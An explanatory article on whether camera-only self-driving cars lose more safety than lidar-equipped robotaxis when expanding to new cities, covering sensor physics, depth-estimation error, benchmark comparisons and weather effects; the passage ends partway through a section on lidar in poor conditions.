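# Can camera-only self-driving match the safety of lidar-equipped robotaxis in new locations?

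## The two kinds of robotaxi and the argument between them

A robotaxi is a taxi that drives itself, with nobody at the wheel. Waymo and Tesla run most of the robotaxis on American roads. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, grew out of a project Google started in 2009. Tesla, the electric-car maker that Elon Musk runs, opened its robotaxi service in Austin, Texas, in June 2025. Waymo's cars use cameras, lidar and radar, a setup called a multi-sensor stack (a "stack" is all the hardware and software between the sensors and the steering). Tesla's stack is camera-only. Engineers have argued for years over which is safer. Now that both companies are opening in several new cities a year, a narrower question has become pressing: whether camera-only cars lose more safety than multi-sensor cars when they move somewhere new.

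### What each sensor records

A camera records the colour and brightness of the light that reaches it from each direction. That is enough to read a stop sign or tell a red light from a green one, and no other sensor on the car can distinguish the colours of a traffic light. But a camera does not record distance. A small object nearby and a large one far away can fill the same patch of the picture, so software has to work out distance from clues such as apparent size or how the picture changes as the car moves. In current cars that software is a neural network, which engineers train on large numbers of examples instead of writing its rules by hand.

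Lidar measures distance by sending out laser pulses and timing their return. Light travels about 30 centimetres in a nanosecond (a billionth of a second), so a pulse that comes back after 200 nanoseconds has hit something about 30 metres away. Millions of pulses give a point cloud, a three-dimensional picture in which every dot is a measured position. Because lidar supplies its own light, it works in the dark. But software still has to work out whether a cluster of dots is a cyclist or a bush.

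Radar does something similar with radio waves, at lower resolution. An object's movement towards or away from the car shifts the frequency of the echo, so one reading gives its speed along that line, whereas a camera system has to compare pictures from different moments. Waymo (2020), presenting the sensors on its Jaguar taxis, described this instant measurement as radar's unique contribution and said it works in rain, fog and snow. Sensor fusion combines the readings from several kinds of sensor into one estimate of the surroundings.

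### Supervised cars and driverless cars

The engineering body SAE International grades driving automation from Level 0 to Level 5 in its standard J3016. At Level 2, the car steers, brakes and accelerates while a human supervises at all times. At Level 4, the system does all the driving within set conditions, called its operational design domain. It also handles the fallback, which means that if it cannot continue, it must reach a minimal risk condition, usually a stop out of traffic, without a human taking over. Waymo's cars carry a second computer that, according to Waymo, runs in the background on every trip and brings the car to a safe stop if the main system fails.

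These grades define who is responsible for what. They do not measure how well a car drives, and a Level 2 car may go a long way without a mistake.

Tesla's naming has made this needlessly hard to follow. The company sells its customers Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 product that changes lanes and responds to traffic signals but requires a driver who is ready to take over at any moment. As Miller notes in *Seeing Like a Sedan*, an essay on the history of the two approaches, Tesla quietly added the word "Supervised" to the name in early 2024. A Tesla taxi with nobody in the driver's seat uses the same cameras and software from the same line of development, but it has to work at Level 4.

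When supervised FSD misjudges something, the driver usually catches it, and the mile counts as crash-free. A billion supervised miles therefore show how safe the car is with a reasonably attentive driver, but not how safe it would have been alone.

### The two sensor suites

| Car | Cameras | Lidar | Radar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tesla robotaxi | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Waymo, fifth generation (Jaguar I-PACE) | 29 | 5 | 6 |
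| Waymo, sixth generation (Ojai, Hyundai IONIQ 5) | 13 | 4 | 6 |

The Tesla sensor count comes from Miller. The full count for the Jaguar comes from the technology site 9to5Google and agrees with Waymo's descriptions, which mention 29 cameras, one 360-degree lidar and four smaller lidars around the sides. The sixth-generation numbers come from Waymo (2024), which puts the new suite's range at up to 500 metres. Waymo began driverless trips with the suite in 2026 on a vehicle named the Ojai, with employees and their guests as the first passengers. In July 2026 the company was still testing the suite on the Hyundai with a specialist in the car.

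Waymo has cut its cameras by more than half and its lidars by only one, so its lower sensor total isn't a sign that it is moving towards Tesla's camera-only approach. Waymo (2026) attributes the drop in cameras to a sharper 17-megapixel sensor, which lets fewer cameras cover the same view. Waymo's cars still have more cameras than Tesla's.

According to the same announcement, the short-range lidars overlap with the cameras, so the software can attach a measured distance to what appears in the picture, accurate to within centimetres when a pedestrian or an opening car door is close by. Waymo also uses machine-learned models to extract information from each sensor, including lidar and radar, so a multi-sensor car uses learned models throughout.

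### How the split arose

Self-driving cars used cameras before they used lidar. In 1995 the German engineer Ernst Dickmanns and his team took a car 1,600 kilometres on open roads, 95 per cent of the way under automatic control, using video cameras to see the road. The system judged distance by comparing successive frames, and Miller explains that a car cutting in ahead was dangerous because the software needed several frames to place it. A set of races that DARPA, the US military's research agency, held between 2004 and 2007 turned engineers towards lidar. No vehicle finished the first race, over 142 miles of desert, and the best got 7.4 miles. A year later five finished. Miller credits sensor fusion for the change. The best vehicle of 2004 had also carried cameras, lidar and radar, but Stanford's winning car of 2005 added software that merged their readings into one consistent model. Carnegie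 Mellon's car then won the 2007 race, through a mock city, with 11 lidars and four radars. Google put Sebastian Thrun, who had led the Stanford team, in charge of its own project in 2009, and most of its later competitors also combined several types of sensor. Tesla moved away from that approach. In 2016 the company began fitting all its cars with cameras and a computer intended for eventual self-driving. It started dropping radar in 2021 and, in 2022, the ultrasonic sensors that measure short distances around the bumpers.

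Musk and Andrej Karpathy, then Tesla's senior director of AI, had set out the reasons at a company event in April 2019. Karpathy's main point was that people already drive with eyes and a brain. "You were not shooting lasers out of your eyes," he told the audience, "and you still ended up here." Road builders design signs, signals and markings for human sight, so the information a driver needs is there in the picture, and Karpathy called lidar a shortcut that gives a false sense of progress. Musk added an objection to HD maps, the detailed maps of lanes, kerbs, signs and signals that Waymo makes in advance. Either a car needs such a map, and fails when the road changes, or it does not need one, and the map is a waste of time. (This is too quick. A map can be useful to a car that could manage without it, as it is to a human driver.)

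Tesla's case also relied on data from its customers' cars. Karpathy described a loop in which engineers find situations the system handles badly, collect similar examples from those cars, retrain the network and send it back to the fleet. By Miller's figures, Tesla had over a billion miles by 2019 from cars with Autopilot, its simpler driver-assistance system, compared with roughly 10 million for Waymo. Tesla's equipment was also far cheaper, at perhaps $2,000 a car, while a Waymo's might have cost more than $100,000.

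### Who runs what in December 2026

Tesla's robotaxis serve Austin, Dallas, Fort Worth, Houston and San Antonio in Texas, and Miami, Orlando and Tampa in Florida, according to Kothari in *The Tesla Cybercab Is Now Available In Dallas*. Tesla also runs a service in the San Francisco Bay Area, but California's rules require a supervising driver in each car, which makes it a Level 2 service. Most of the fleet consists of Model Ys, which anyone can buy. The Cybercab, a two-seater without a steering wheel or pedals, began paid rides in Austin on 3 September, as Potter reports in *Tesla Will Sell Cybercabs By The End Of 2026*. It reached Dallas in November and is due in Miami on 10 December.

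It is less clear how far these cars have driven without supervision. On 2 December Tesla announced 10 million autonomous miles, but Kothari notes in *Tesla Robotaxis Have Surpassed 10 Million Autonomous Miles* that the company did not say whether the total includes supervised rides or earlier testing. In early September, TechRadar's *Tesla Cybercab finally hits the roads after two-year wait* put the unsupervised total at one million. A crowd-sourced tracker puts the fleet at a little over 1,300 cars. If all of them had been on the road since September, each would have needed to drive about 77 miles a day to add the other nine million, which a busy taxi can manage. All 10 million miles could therefore have been driverless, but this calculation does not show that they were.

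Waymo is much bigger. It has 13 operating areas, according to *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars* (Aguilar Prieto, 2026). *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026) had put the number at 14 cities in September, when Denver, San Diego and Tampa opened. The counts probably differ because one is of cities and the other of metropolitan areas. In mid-November a Waymo spokesperson said the company was providing over half a million trips a week. The forecasting site FutureSearch notes that this figure has barely changed since March, although weekly driverless miles rose by about half between the second quarter and late November. Waymo reports that its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver by the end of June.

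Those rides are concentrated in California, where the state regulator recorded about 357,000 a week in September, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). Compared with the half a million total, that is around seven rides in ten. Most of them must have been in the Bay Area and Los Angeles, since San Diego had only just opened. Waymo does have experience in new places, but it is still a modest part of its total.

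Waymo has also had to stop driving on some roads. On 5 November three of its driverless cars entered a construction zone on a California freeway, and the next day another tried to get past highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles then barred the company's driverless cars from freeways, though they could still use city streets. ABC News' *Waymo suspends all driverless taxi rides on freeways after ban in California* (2026) reports that Waymo responded by stopping freeway rides in all five areas that had them. The company says that the construction-zone incidents caused no injuries or collisions.

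Most other operators use lidar, as Waymo does. Zoox, which Amazon owns, opened rides to the public in Las Vegas in September 2025, in a vehicle with lidar and radar and no steering wheel. Baidu's Apollo Go also uses lidar in its driverless taxis in Wuhan and other Chinese cities. Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, also had lidar and radar on its cars, but it never managed to relaunch after a serious accident in San Francisco.

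Tesla's ambitions go well beyond nine services. Ehsan (2026), in *Elon Musk Is "99% Confident" Tesla's Unsupervised Self-Driving Will Work Everywhere*, reports that Musk expects unsupervised self-driving to work anywhere on Earth in 2027, though he became more cautious minutes later when a shareholder asked about owning a Cybercab. Musk's forecasts have a poor record. In 2019 he predicted that fully capable cars would arrive by the middle of 2020. But if Tesla plans to drive everywhere, the argument is mostly about performance in unfamiliar places.

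### The argument in premises

The case against camera-only cars in new places runs as follows.

1. To drive safely, a driverless car needs good estimates of where the things around it are and how they are moving.
2. A camera-only car gets these estimates from learned models, which make more errors in scenes unlike those in their training data.
3. Lidar measures distance directly, whether or not the scene is familiar.
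4. The other safeguards that might catch an error, such as detailed maps and local testing, are thinner in a new place.
5. So a move to a new place costs a camera-only car more safety than it costs a multi-sensor car.

The conclusion is only about how much safety each kind of car loses in a new place. It leaves open whether camera-only cars are safe enough, and whether they are less safe than multi-sensor cars on streets they know well. "More" is also ambiguous, because the loss can be measured in extra crashes per mile or as a percentage. In an invented example, a camera-only car goes from 2 crashes per million miles at home to 3 in a new city, while a multi-sensor car goes from 1 to 1.6. The camera-only car has the larger increase in crashes per million miles (1 against 0.6), but the multi-sensor car has the larger percentage increase (60% against 50%). Extra crashes per mile are the sensible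 measure because crashes are what hurt people, but a writer who quotes percentages could use the same data to support the opposite conclusion.

Hardly anyone disputes that the car needs good estimates of position and movement. Karpathy's case assumes it.

The claim about learned models rests on distribution shift, a difference between the situations a model was trained on and those in which it is now used. Miller's best-known examples are two fatal crashes in Florida, in May 2016 and March 2019, in which Teslas on Autopilot hit the sides of white trailers crossing the road. According to Miller, federal investigators found that the vision system had failed to detect a white truck against a bright sky. The crashes show that a vision system can miss a very large object when it looks unusual. They are weaker evidence against camera-only cars in particular, because both happened before Tesla stopped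 using radar, so the cars crashed despite having a second kind of sensor and a human driver.

The most direct illustration of the case for lidar comes from Waymo. *Waymo experimenting with a generative AI frontier model* (Mathews, 2025) describes a talk in which Srikanth Thirumalai, the company's vice president of onboard engineering, showed a video of lidar detecting people about to jump into the road when the cameras had not. The car avoided them. Waymo chose the clip, however, and a video cannot show how often lidar makes the difference. Thirumalai would not say directly whether camera-only systems were safe for public roads, since the two sides lack comparable safety figures.

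The premise about thinner safeguards needs the most care, because Waymo prepares each city before opening to the public. It first maps the lane markings, signs, kerbs and crossings. For the cities it opened this year, Waymo's posts describe specialists behind the wheel at first, then driverless trips for employees, then public rides. In Dallas, the company took riders from a waiting list in February and opened to everyone in August. Tesla also keeps its taxis inside a geofence, the mapped boundary of the service, but Musk has rejected HD maps on principle. Both companies therefore lack local experience in a new city, and Tesla also lacks HD maps. If Tesla spent long enough in each city with supervising drivers, much of this premise would no longer hold.

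Defenders of camera-only cars reply that lidar systems also depend on learned models, because measuring an object's position doesn't identify it or predict what it will do next. They add that Tesla's customers have already driven in far more places than any robotaxi company has, so the model may have been trained on driving in a city that is new to the taxi service. They can also argue that many failures in new places don't come from misjudging distance. For example, the Waymos that drove into a freeway construction zone in November had lidar.

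## Measuring distance and inferring it

A lidar calculates distance with the formula R = c·t/2, where R is the distance to the surface, c is the speed of light, and t is the time between the pulse leaving and its echo arriving. The formula divides by 2 because the light covers the distance twice. An echo from 100 metres away takes about 667 nanoseconds. A timing error of one nanosecond changes the measured distance by 15 centimetres, whether the surface is 10 metres away or 200. The formula does not depend on what the surface is or whether anyone has driven past it before, which gives the third premise of the argument initial support.

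Real surfaces slightly disturb a lidar's timing. *VisionSIM* (2026), which presents a simulator for robot sensor faults, lists three such effects for single-photon lidars. In range walk, a strong echo triggers the detector sooner than a weak one, so a bright surface registers slightly too near. In pile-up, the first photons to arrive briefly prevent the detector from registering later ones, which also makes the surface register too near. In saturation, more light arrives than the detector can count. Engineers can correct for much of this, and the remaining error is usually on the order of centimetres.

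### Distance from two pictures

Cameras don't time reflected light as lidar does, so software has to calculate distance from geometry. The simplest method is stereo, which uses two cameras side by side. An object appears in a slightly different place in each picture, and this shift, called the disparity, is larger for nearer objects. The distance is Z = f·B/d, where f is the focal length of the lens in pixels, B is the gap between the cameras (the baseline) and d is the disparity in pixels.

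To find d, the software has to pick out the same point in both pictures, and it may be off by a fraction of a pixel. Differentiating the formula shows that a matching error of δd gives a distance error of about Z²·δd/(f·B), so doubling the distance quadruples the error. The table gives this error for a focal length of 2,000 pixels, a baseline of half a metre and a matching error of a quarter of a pixel, alongside the distance error of a lidar whose timing is off by one nanosecond.

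| Distance | Disparity | Stereo error | Lidar error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 m | 20 pixels | 0.6 m | 0.15 m |
| 100 m | 10 pixels | 2.5 m | 0.15 m |
| 200 m | 5 pixels | 10 m | 0.15 m |

With these numbers, stereo is more precise than lidar within about 24 metres, but at 200 metres lidar is more than 60 times as precise.

A longer lens or a wider baseline shrinks the stereo error in proportion. According to Miller, Tesla's cameras have overlapping views so that software can compare them, and the forward-facing ones have different focal lengths. Cameras that share a windscreen usually sit much closer together than half a metre. With 10 centimetres between them, every stereo error in the table would be five times as large, or 12.5 metres at 100 metres.

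Stereo also needs the two cameras to stay aligned. Turning one camera by about 0.007 degrees shifts its image by a quarter of a pixel. *MambaFusion* (Narayanan, Sai and colleagues, 2026) cites studies in which the alignment between cameras and lidar drifted by half a degree to two degrees on vehicles in service, because of heat, vibration and stress on the mountings. If one stereo camera turned by half a degree, its image would shift by about 17 pixels, more than the whole disparity at 100 metres. A stereo system therefore has to keep re-estimating its alignment as the car drives.

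### One camera, and a car driving straight

In many directions, a car has only one camera, and a single image doesn't determine scale by itself. An object H metres tall at a distance of Z metres is f·H/Z pixels tall in the image, where f is the focal length in pixels. If f is 2,000, a car 1.5 metres tall at 50 metres and a lorry 3 metres tall at 100 metres are both 60 pixels tall. Inferring distance therefore requires an estimate of the object's real height. In practice this comes from training, because a network that has processed many cars has in effect learned how tall they are.

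Software can also estimate a car's distance from where its tyres meet the road in the image. If the camera is 1.5 metres above a flat road, that point appears 30 pixels below the horizon for a car 100 metres ahead. The method assumes that the road is flat and the camera is level. If the camera tilts up or down by a tenth of a degree and the software does not correct for it, the estimate comes out at about 90 or 113 metres, depending on the direction. A gentle slope can cause a similar error.

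These assumptions hold on most roads most of the time, which is why learned depth works as well as it does. They are also the reason for the second premise. An unusually low trailer, a child on a very small bicycle or a type of three-wheeled vehicle that is rare in the training data can each make apparent size a misleading guide to distance. A lidar's range to the same object is unaffected.

A moving camera can recover scale by comparing pictures taken from two places, using the car's wheels to measure the distance between them. This method, called motion parallax, works well for things off to the side but badly for things straight ahead, where a crash is most likely to come from. Suppose a car moves forward 3 metres, which takes a tenth of a second at 108 kilometres an hour. A sign 100 metres ahead and 10 metres to the side shifts by about 6 pixels in the picture. A point 100 metres ahead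 and 1 metre to the side shifts by 0.6 of a pixel, so a quarter-pixel error is some 40% of the shift. A point exactly on the car's line of travel does not shift at all.

Estimating distance from parallax also requires the object to be standing still. A car ahead moving at the same speed in the same direction doesn't change in the image from one frame to the next, whether it is 30 metres away or 100.

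### How a network learns depth

Engineers train a depth network by comparing its predicted distance for each pixel of an image with the true distance, then adjusting the network to reduce the difference. The true distances usually come from lidar. One lidar sweep leaves most pixels without a value, so the method in *Foundation4D* (2026), a paper from the chip maker NVIDIA, combines many sweeps. For everything that stands still, it uses the sweeps from a whole clip. For each moving object, it uses up to ten, after shifting the points to allow for the object's movement. It then projects the combined points into each camera's image. The boxes that mark objects in nuScenes, a public driving dataset that many researchers use, also come from lidar data, according to *SimPB++* (2026).

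Most published camera-only models therefore learned partly from lidar data. A company can still run its fleet without lidar by using a few lidar-equipped test cars to make training labels, but those labels cover only the places the test cars went. Researchers can also train depth networks without lidar by checking whether the predicted depth correctly forecasts the next video frame, which lets them use video from any car.

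Scale needs attention in training too. *Geometry-Grounded Unified 3D Perception for Autonomous Driving* (Xu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) builds on VGGT, a general-purpose network that reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from photographs. VGGT does not take camera calibration as an input, so it cannot reliably recover absolute size, and the researchers had to give it each camera's position and lens details.

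*Foundation4D* gives a fair idea of how accurate learned depth now is. Its average depth error is 9% on data released by Waymo and 15% on nuScenes, where roughly one pixel in seven is off by more than a quarter of the true distance. These figures somewhat understate the model's error, because the researchers removed any error in overall scale before scoring it. They did this by multiplying all the depths in each stretch of video by a single correction, calculated from the cameras' true path.

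Depth maps cover only surfaces that a camera can see, and object detectors put boxes only around the kinds of object they learned to recognise. An occupancy network tries to overcome both limits. It divides the space around the car into small cubes and predicts which are occupied, and often what occupies them and how it is moving. The car could then steer round a sofa on the motorway even if the sofa fitted none of the network's categories. Tesla's engineers presented such a network in 2022, and it is their most direct answer to Miller's point that lidar detects physical objects whatever they look like.

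This is only a partial answer, because the network still has to learn which cubes are full. *Foundation4D* has the best result in its comparison of camera-only models on OpenOccupancy, a test built on nuScenes with cubes 20 centimetres across. The model scores 27.4%, against 25.5% for the previous best. The score is the volume that is both marked full and actually full, divided by the volume that is either. The test is harsh, since a thin wall predicted one cube too far away counts as wrong in both places. Even so, the scores differ by category, and the model does worst on the small upright objects that a car most needs to avoid. When it also has to name what it finds, it scores 40% for the road surface, 11% for pedestrians and 8% for traffic cones.

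### How wide the gap is on a public benchmark

nuScenes is also the usual place to compare cameras with lidar. It holds 1,000 scenes of about 20 seconds each from Boston and Singapore, which researchers recorded with six cameras, five radars and a lidar with 32 beams. A detector has to place a three-dimensional box around every object in ten categories. A box counts as correct if its centre lies close enough to the true one, and the scorers repeat the test with limits of 0.5, 1, 2 and 4 metres. Averaging over these limits and over the ten categories gives the mean average precision, or mAP. It runs from 0 to 100 and rises as a detector finds more of the objects and raises fewer false alarms. The nuScenes detection score, or NDS, combines mAP with errors in position, size, heading, speed and other attributes.

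| Sensors | mAP | NDS |
|---|---|---|
| Cameras only, August 2026 | 59.2 | 65.3 |
| Cameras only, using later frames, October 2026 | 60.9 | 66.5 |
| Lidar only, September 2026 | 67.8 | 72.2 |
| Cameras and lidar, as listed in February 2026 | 74.7 | 77.5 |

All four results are on the 150 validation scenes. The August model comes from Xu and colleagues. The October model, from NVIDIA, processes eight labelled frames at a time, so it uses pictures taken after the moment it is scored on, which a car on the road could not do. The lidar-only result comes from *PointLAM* (2026). The fused result is for SparseLIF, as listed by Narayanan and colleagues. They give slightly higher scores for their own model, 74.9 mAP and 77.9 NDS, but the errors they report for it elsewhere in the paper would limit its NDS to about 71, so SparseLIF is the safer comparison.

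The best camera-only models are therefore about 14 to 16 points of mAP behind the fused one, and 7 to 9 points behind lidar alone. The difference is clearest in position. The August model misplaces the objects it detects by half a metre on average, while MV2DFusion, another camera-lidar model that Narayanan and colleagues list, is off by a quarter of a metre on the benchmark's separate test scenes.

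On the nuScenes benchmark, PETRv2, a camera-only detector from 2022, scored 42.1. The best camera-only models now match CenterPoint, a widely used lidar detector from 2021 that scores 59.6, but lidar and fused models have improved in the meantime. All of these are research models, mostly trained on a few hundred short scenes, and neither Tesla nor Waymo publishes nuScenes results. Tesla trains on far more video, so its gap with lidar could be smaller, but nobody outside the company can measure it.

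nuScenes scores objects only out to 30 to 50 metres, depending on the category. That covers most city driving, but a car doing 65 miles an hour needs around 100 metres to stop, allowing half a second to react and firm braking at 5 metres per second squared. On NVIDIA's own longer-range data, *Foundation4D* scores 52 mAP for the five main categories of road user within 64 metres, and 11 between 108 and 200 metres. The drop shows how hard the far range is for a good camera model. It doesn't measure the disadvantage of cameras, because the paper gives no lidar result for comparison and lidar detectors also get worse with distance. Miller gives Tesla's own estimate that its cars can see vehicles about 250 metres ahead, but detecting a vehicle at that distance is much easier than working out exactly where it is.

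Käppeler, Çiçek and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging Previous-Traversal Point Cloud Map Priors for Camera-Based 3D Object Detection*, attribute the difficulty of camera-based detection to depth ambiguity. Their camera-only system performs better when it can use lidar maps from earlier drives along the same road, and it improves most at locating objects. It would not have this help on a street that nobody has mapped.

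Miller also argues that cameras take longer than lidar to estimate distance, for example when a car comes over the crest of a hill and there is a stopped vehicle on the other side. Lidar measures the distance at once. He is right about parallax between successive frames, but stereo needs only two pictures from the same instant, and a network can make a rough guess from a single frame. NVIDIA's researchers measured how much waiting helps by giving one network different lengths of video. It scored 37.0 mAP with two frames 0.07 seconds apart, 42.1 with half a second of video, and 47.0 with two seconds. The network reaches most of its accuracy almost immediately, but its estimates are worse for an object that has just come into view than for one the car has been following. At motorway speed, the car covers about 15 metres in half a second.

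### Where lidar falls short

The fused model scores 74.7 and lidar alone 67.8, so measured distance is clearly not all that matters. Lidar cannot read a sign or detect that a brake light has come on. Its measurements are also sparse at long range. If neighbouring beams are 0.2 degrees apart, their dots are 17 centimetres apart at 50 metres and 70 centimetres apart at 200, so a person at 200 metres might return two or three dots. With the lens used in the earlier examples, the same person would appear in the camera image about 17 pixels tall and 5 wide. The camera therefore captures far more detail about what is there, though lidar measures its distance far more accurately.

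Echoes also weaken with the square of distance, so a pulse reflected from a large surface at 200 metres comes back 16 times weaker than one from 50 metres. A dark coat that reflects 10% of the light returns an eighth as much as a white van that reflects 80%, so the lidar can detect the coat only out to a little over a third of the range at which it can detect the van.

Mirror-like surfaces such as polished metal, still water and glass cause a different fault. They can deflect the pulse so that no echo returns, which leaves a hole in the point cloud. If the deflected pulse hits something else and comes back the same way, the lidar times it correctly but records an object where there is none, at a distance equal to the length of the whole detour.

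Cao, Jaber and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving*, looked at which objects each sensor misses. They took about 400,000 labelled objects from three public datasets and recorded whether a camera detector, a lidar detector or both had found each one. The camera alone found 16.8% of traffic cones and 2.9% of trucks, a difference that did not depend on range. Detections by the camera alone were most common between 10 and 30 metres, a range that designers usually leave to lidar. Traffic cones mark out construction zones, so this is a practical weakness. (It doesn't explain why Waymo's cars drove into one in November, since those cars also had cameras.)

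Images can also help catch a lidar detector's mistakes. *Open-vocabulary 3D object detection with promptable segmentation* (2026) checked whether a separate image model found an object of the same kind in the same place as each of CenterPoint's boxes. Lowering the confidence of the boxes that failed this check raised CenterPoint from 59.6 to 63.0 mAP, with no further training.

The third premise therefore holds only in part. Lidar measures the distance to each dot even in an unfamiliar scene, but the learned models that interpret the dots can fail there just as a camera network can. These measurements are still useful because a car can avoid driving through a dense cluster of dots without knowing what the cluster is. A camera-only car can do the same only if its network has correctly predicted that something is there.

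### Whether a car needs distance in metres

The first premise is that a car needs good estimates of where things are. A supporter of cameras can accept this and still deny that the estimates have to be in metres. An object W metres wide at distance Z has a width in the picture of w = f·W/Z, where f is the camera's focal length. As the car closes on the object at speed v, that width grows at a rate of f·W·v/Z². Dividing the width by its rate of growth cancels both f and W and gives Z/v, the time until the two meet if nothing changes. A camera can therefore measure time to contact from the width of an object's image and how fast it is growing, without knowing the object's real size or distance.

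A car 1.8 metres wide, 60 metres ahead and closing at 20 metres a second is 3 seconds away. Its image is 60 pixels wide and grows by about 2 pixels in a tenth of a second. If the measured growth is off by a quarter of a pixel, the estimated time to collision falls between 2.6 and 3.3 seconds, which is accurate enough to brake on. At 150 metres the same car is 7.5 seconds away, and its image is only 24 pixels wide and grows by a third of a pixel in a tenth of a second. The same quarter-pixel error then gives an estimate anywhere from 4 to 32 seconds. Watching for half a second narrows this to between about 6 and 8 seconds. The camera needs more time to judge distant objects, but at 150 metres there is usually enough.

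For a stationary obstacle, time to contact is nearly all the car needs to work out how hard to brake. The closing speed is the car's own speed, v, which it knows from its wheels, and the steady braking required is v/(2τ), where τ is the time to contact. At 20 metres a second with 3 seconds left, this is 3.3 metres per second squared, which is firm but ordinary braking.

Time to contact works less well with moving traffic. A vehicle 3 seconds away may be 6 metres ahead and closing at 2 metres a second, or 60 metres ahead and closing at 20. The second case needs ten times as much braking, but the image grows at the same proportional rate in both. To tell them apart, the car needs the distance, the vehicle's real size or the closing speed, which radar measures directly. Time to contact also can't be used to judge whether a gap is wide enough or how much room to leave a cyclist. So the reply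 weakens the first premise mainly for emergency braking.

### Planning from cameras alone

An end-to-end planner takes the reply further, because it goes from pictures to a path for the car with no fixed step at which it has to produce a distance. *PRIX* (Wozniak, Liu and colleagues, first posted in July 2025) describes one that uses only the current camera pictures, the car's own speed and acceleration, and a navigation command. It outputs eight points covering the next four seconds. It scored 87.8 on version 1 of NAVSIM, a public planning benchmark. The best model in the comparison, DiffusionDrive, also used lidar and scored 88.1, while TransFuser, another model with lidar, scored 84.0. All the models used the same small image network, so the comparison was fair to cameras.

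An experiment in the same paper makes it less clear that geometry can be left out. When the researchers trained the network only to copy human paths, it scored 70.4. Also training it to locate other road users in three-dimensional boxes raised the score to 82.3. Training it to label parts of the scene, such as the drivable area, raised it to 85.7, and using all the tasks together gave 87.8. The planner scored higher when it was trained to work out where things are, even though it doesn't have to output distances when driving.

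Camera-only planners have since moved well ahead. *EponaX* (2026), from the World Model Team at Horizon Robotics, a Chinese maker of driving chips and software, has the highest score in its own comparison on NAVSIM v1. In November 2026 it scored 92.5 with six cameras, against 94.8 for the human drivers whose trips make up the benchmark. *SUV* (2026) had scored 90.8 in August with a single front camera. On version 2 of the benchmark, humans score 97.9 under the rules that Horizon uses. *EponaX* scores 91.8 on that version, and *Adaptive-WAM* (2026) scores 89.9, also with one front camera.

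The best model with lidar in Horizon's table is still DiffusionDrive, at 88.1. *EponaX* has 3.1 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that training sets), compared with 37 million for *PRIX*, and it learned from about 35,000 hours of driving. No model of that size in the table uses lidar. The progress comes from larger models and more video, and the table doesn't show what lidar would add to such models.

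NAVSIM's design also limits what it can show about sensors. As *Imagine Smarter, Drive Faster* (2026) explains, the planner gets a recorded scene and submits one path for the next four seconds. A simulation drives the car along that path while other road users repeat their recorded movements. The score is NC · DAC · (5·EP + 5·TTC + 2·C)/12, where NC stands for avoiding at-fault collisions, DAC for staying on the drivable area, EP for progress, TTC for keeping a safe time to collision and C for comfort. Because NC and DAC multiply everything else, an at-fault crash can reduce the scene's score to zero.

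In such a test, other road users don't react to the car, and small errors can't grow into large ones. Version 2 partly fixes this by also scoring follow-up scenes that start from slightly different positions. On a set of difficult scenes where the benchmark multiplies the scores from the two stages, *EponaX* drops to 48.3, which is still the best in its table.

The average is also a poor measure of rare events, which determine whether a driverless car is safe. *EponaX* scores 99.3 out of 100 for avoiding at-fault collisions, which taken literally would mean a crash about every 140 scenes, or every ten minutes of driving. That isn't a real crash rate, because the simulated traffic can't swerve or brake for the car. But a benchmark in which the best model appears to crash every ten minutes can't detect a difference that shows up once in a million miles.

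*Bench2Drive-Plan* (2026) gives more direct evidence that the score is insensitive to perception. It tested planners that receive the true positions of everything in the scene, as if from perfect sensors. The best of them scored 87.9 on NAVSIM, only about four points above the strongest sensor-based planner in that study. *EponaX*, which uses camera images, scores higher than any of these planners. If knowing every position perfectly adds so little, the benchmark can hardly show what lidar is worth. Position may well not be what limits planners in ordinary traffic, as a defender of cameras could argue, but cars seldom crash in ordinary traffic.

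In Horizon's own road tests, versions of its planner with nearly equal offline scores performed very differently. A version that also received the car's current motion as an input scored 90.7 on NAVSIM v1, against 90.2 for one that didn't. On one 20-kilometre lap of a route in Shanghai, the safety driver had to intervene 63 times with the first version and 8 times with the second, because the first tended to continue whatever the car was already doing. Another pair scored 90.2 and 90.3 and needed 76 and 9 interventions respectively. Traffic varied between laps, but not by enough to explain differences this large.

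The finished planner then drove about 240 kilometres on four routes, with 64 interventions. About four in five concerned traffic lights or the route to follow, mistakes that have nothing to do with distance and that lidar would have done little to prevent. The other 12, which included turns taken too wide, were safety-related, a rate of one every 20 kilometres. At that rate the planner is nowhere near ready to drive without supervision, and 240 kilometres is far too short a test to reveal rare errors in judging distance.

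## Glare, darkness, fog and dust

Every method of judging distance from camera images needs a usable image. Low sun, darkness, fog and dust each degrade the image differently, and software can repair only some of the damage.

### How a camera loses information

A camera pixel turns incoming light into electrons and counts them. It can hold perhaps 10,000, and once it is full, everything brighter comes out as the same white. Dim light makes the image noisier. Light arrives at random, so a count of N electrons varies by about √N from one picture to the next. A count of 10,000 varies by 100, or 1%, but a count of 10 varies by about 3, or 32%.

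Some of the light from a low sun scatters inside the lens and off dirt on the windscreen, which spreads a veil of light over the rest of the picture. Suppose a white trailer is 10% darker than the sky behind it. If the sky gives 10,000 electrons a pixel, the trailer gives 9,000, and the difference of 1,000 is ten times the random variation. Now add a veil four times as bright as the sky. The camera has to cut its exposure to a fifth to avoid saturating its pixels, so the difference shrinks to 200 electrons, about twice the random variation. A trailer covers thousands of pixels, so software can average over them and still find its edge if its training prepared it to, but it may miss a small object with the same contrast.

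At night the camera depends on street lamps and the car's headlights. A headlight's beam spreads out, so the light that reaches a pedestrian falls with the square of the distance. Dipped beams also point downwards to avoid dazzling other drivers, so further off they light little more than a person's legs. Miller points out that headlights mostly help with reflective things such as signs and lane lines, and much less with debris or people in dark clothes.

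Fog and dust scatter an object's light away from the camera and scatter daylight into it, so contrast falls by a fixed proportion with every metre. Meteorologists traditionally define visibility as the distance at which a black object keeps 2% of its contrast against the horizon. If visibility is 100 metres, the object keeps about 14% of its contrast at 50 metres.

### Lidar and radar in the same conditions

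Lidar works at least as well at night as by day. A filter in front of its detectors blocks most sunlight by passing only light close to the laser's wavelength. Low sun still adds noise and false points and shortens the range, especially towards the sun. Miller writes that a car with lidar can keep its speed while driving into a sunset. That is plausible for avoiding obstacles, but the car still needs its cameras to tell whether a traffic light is red.

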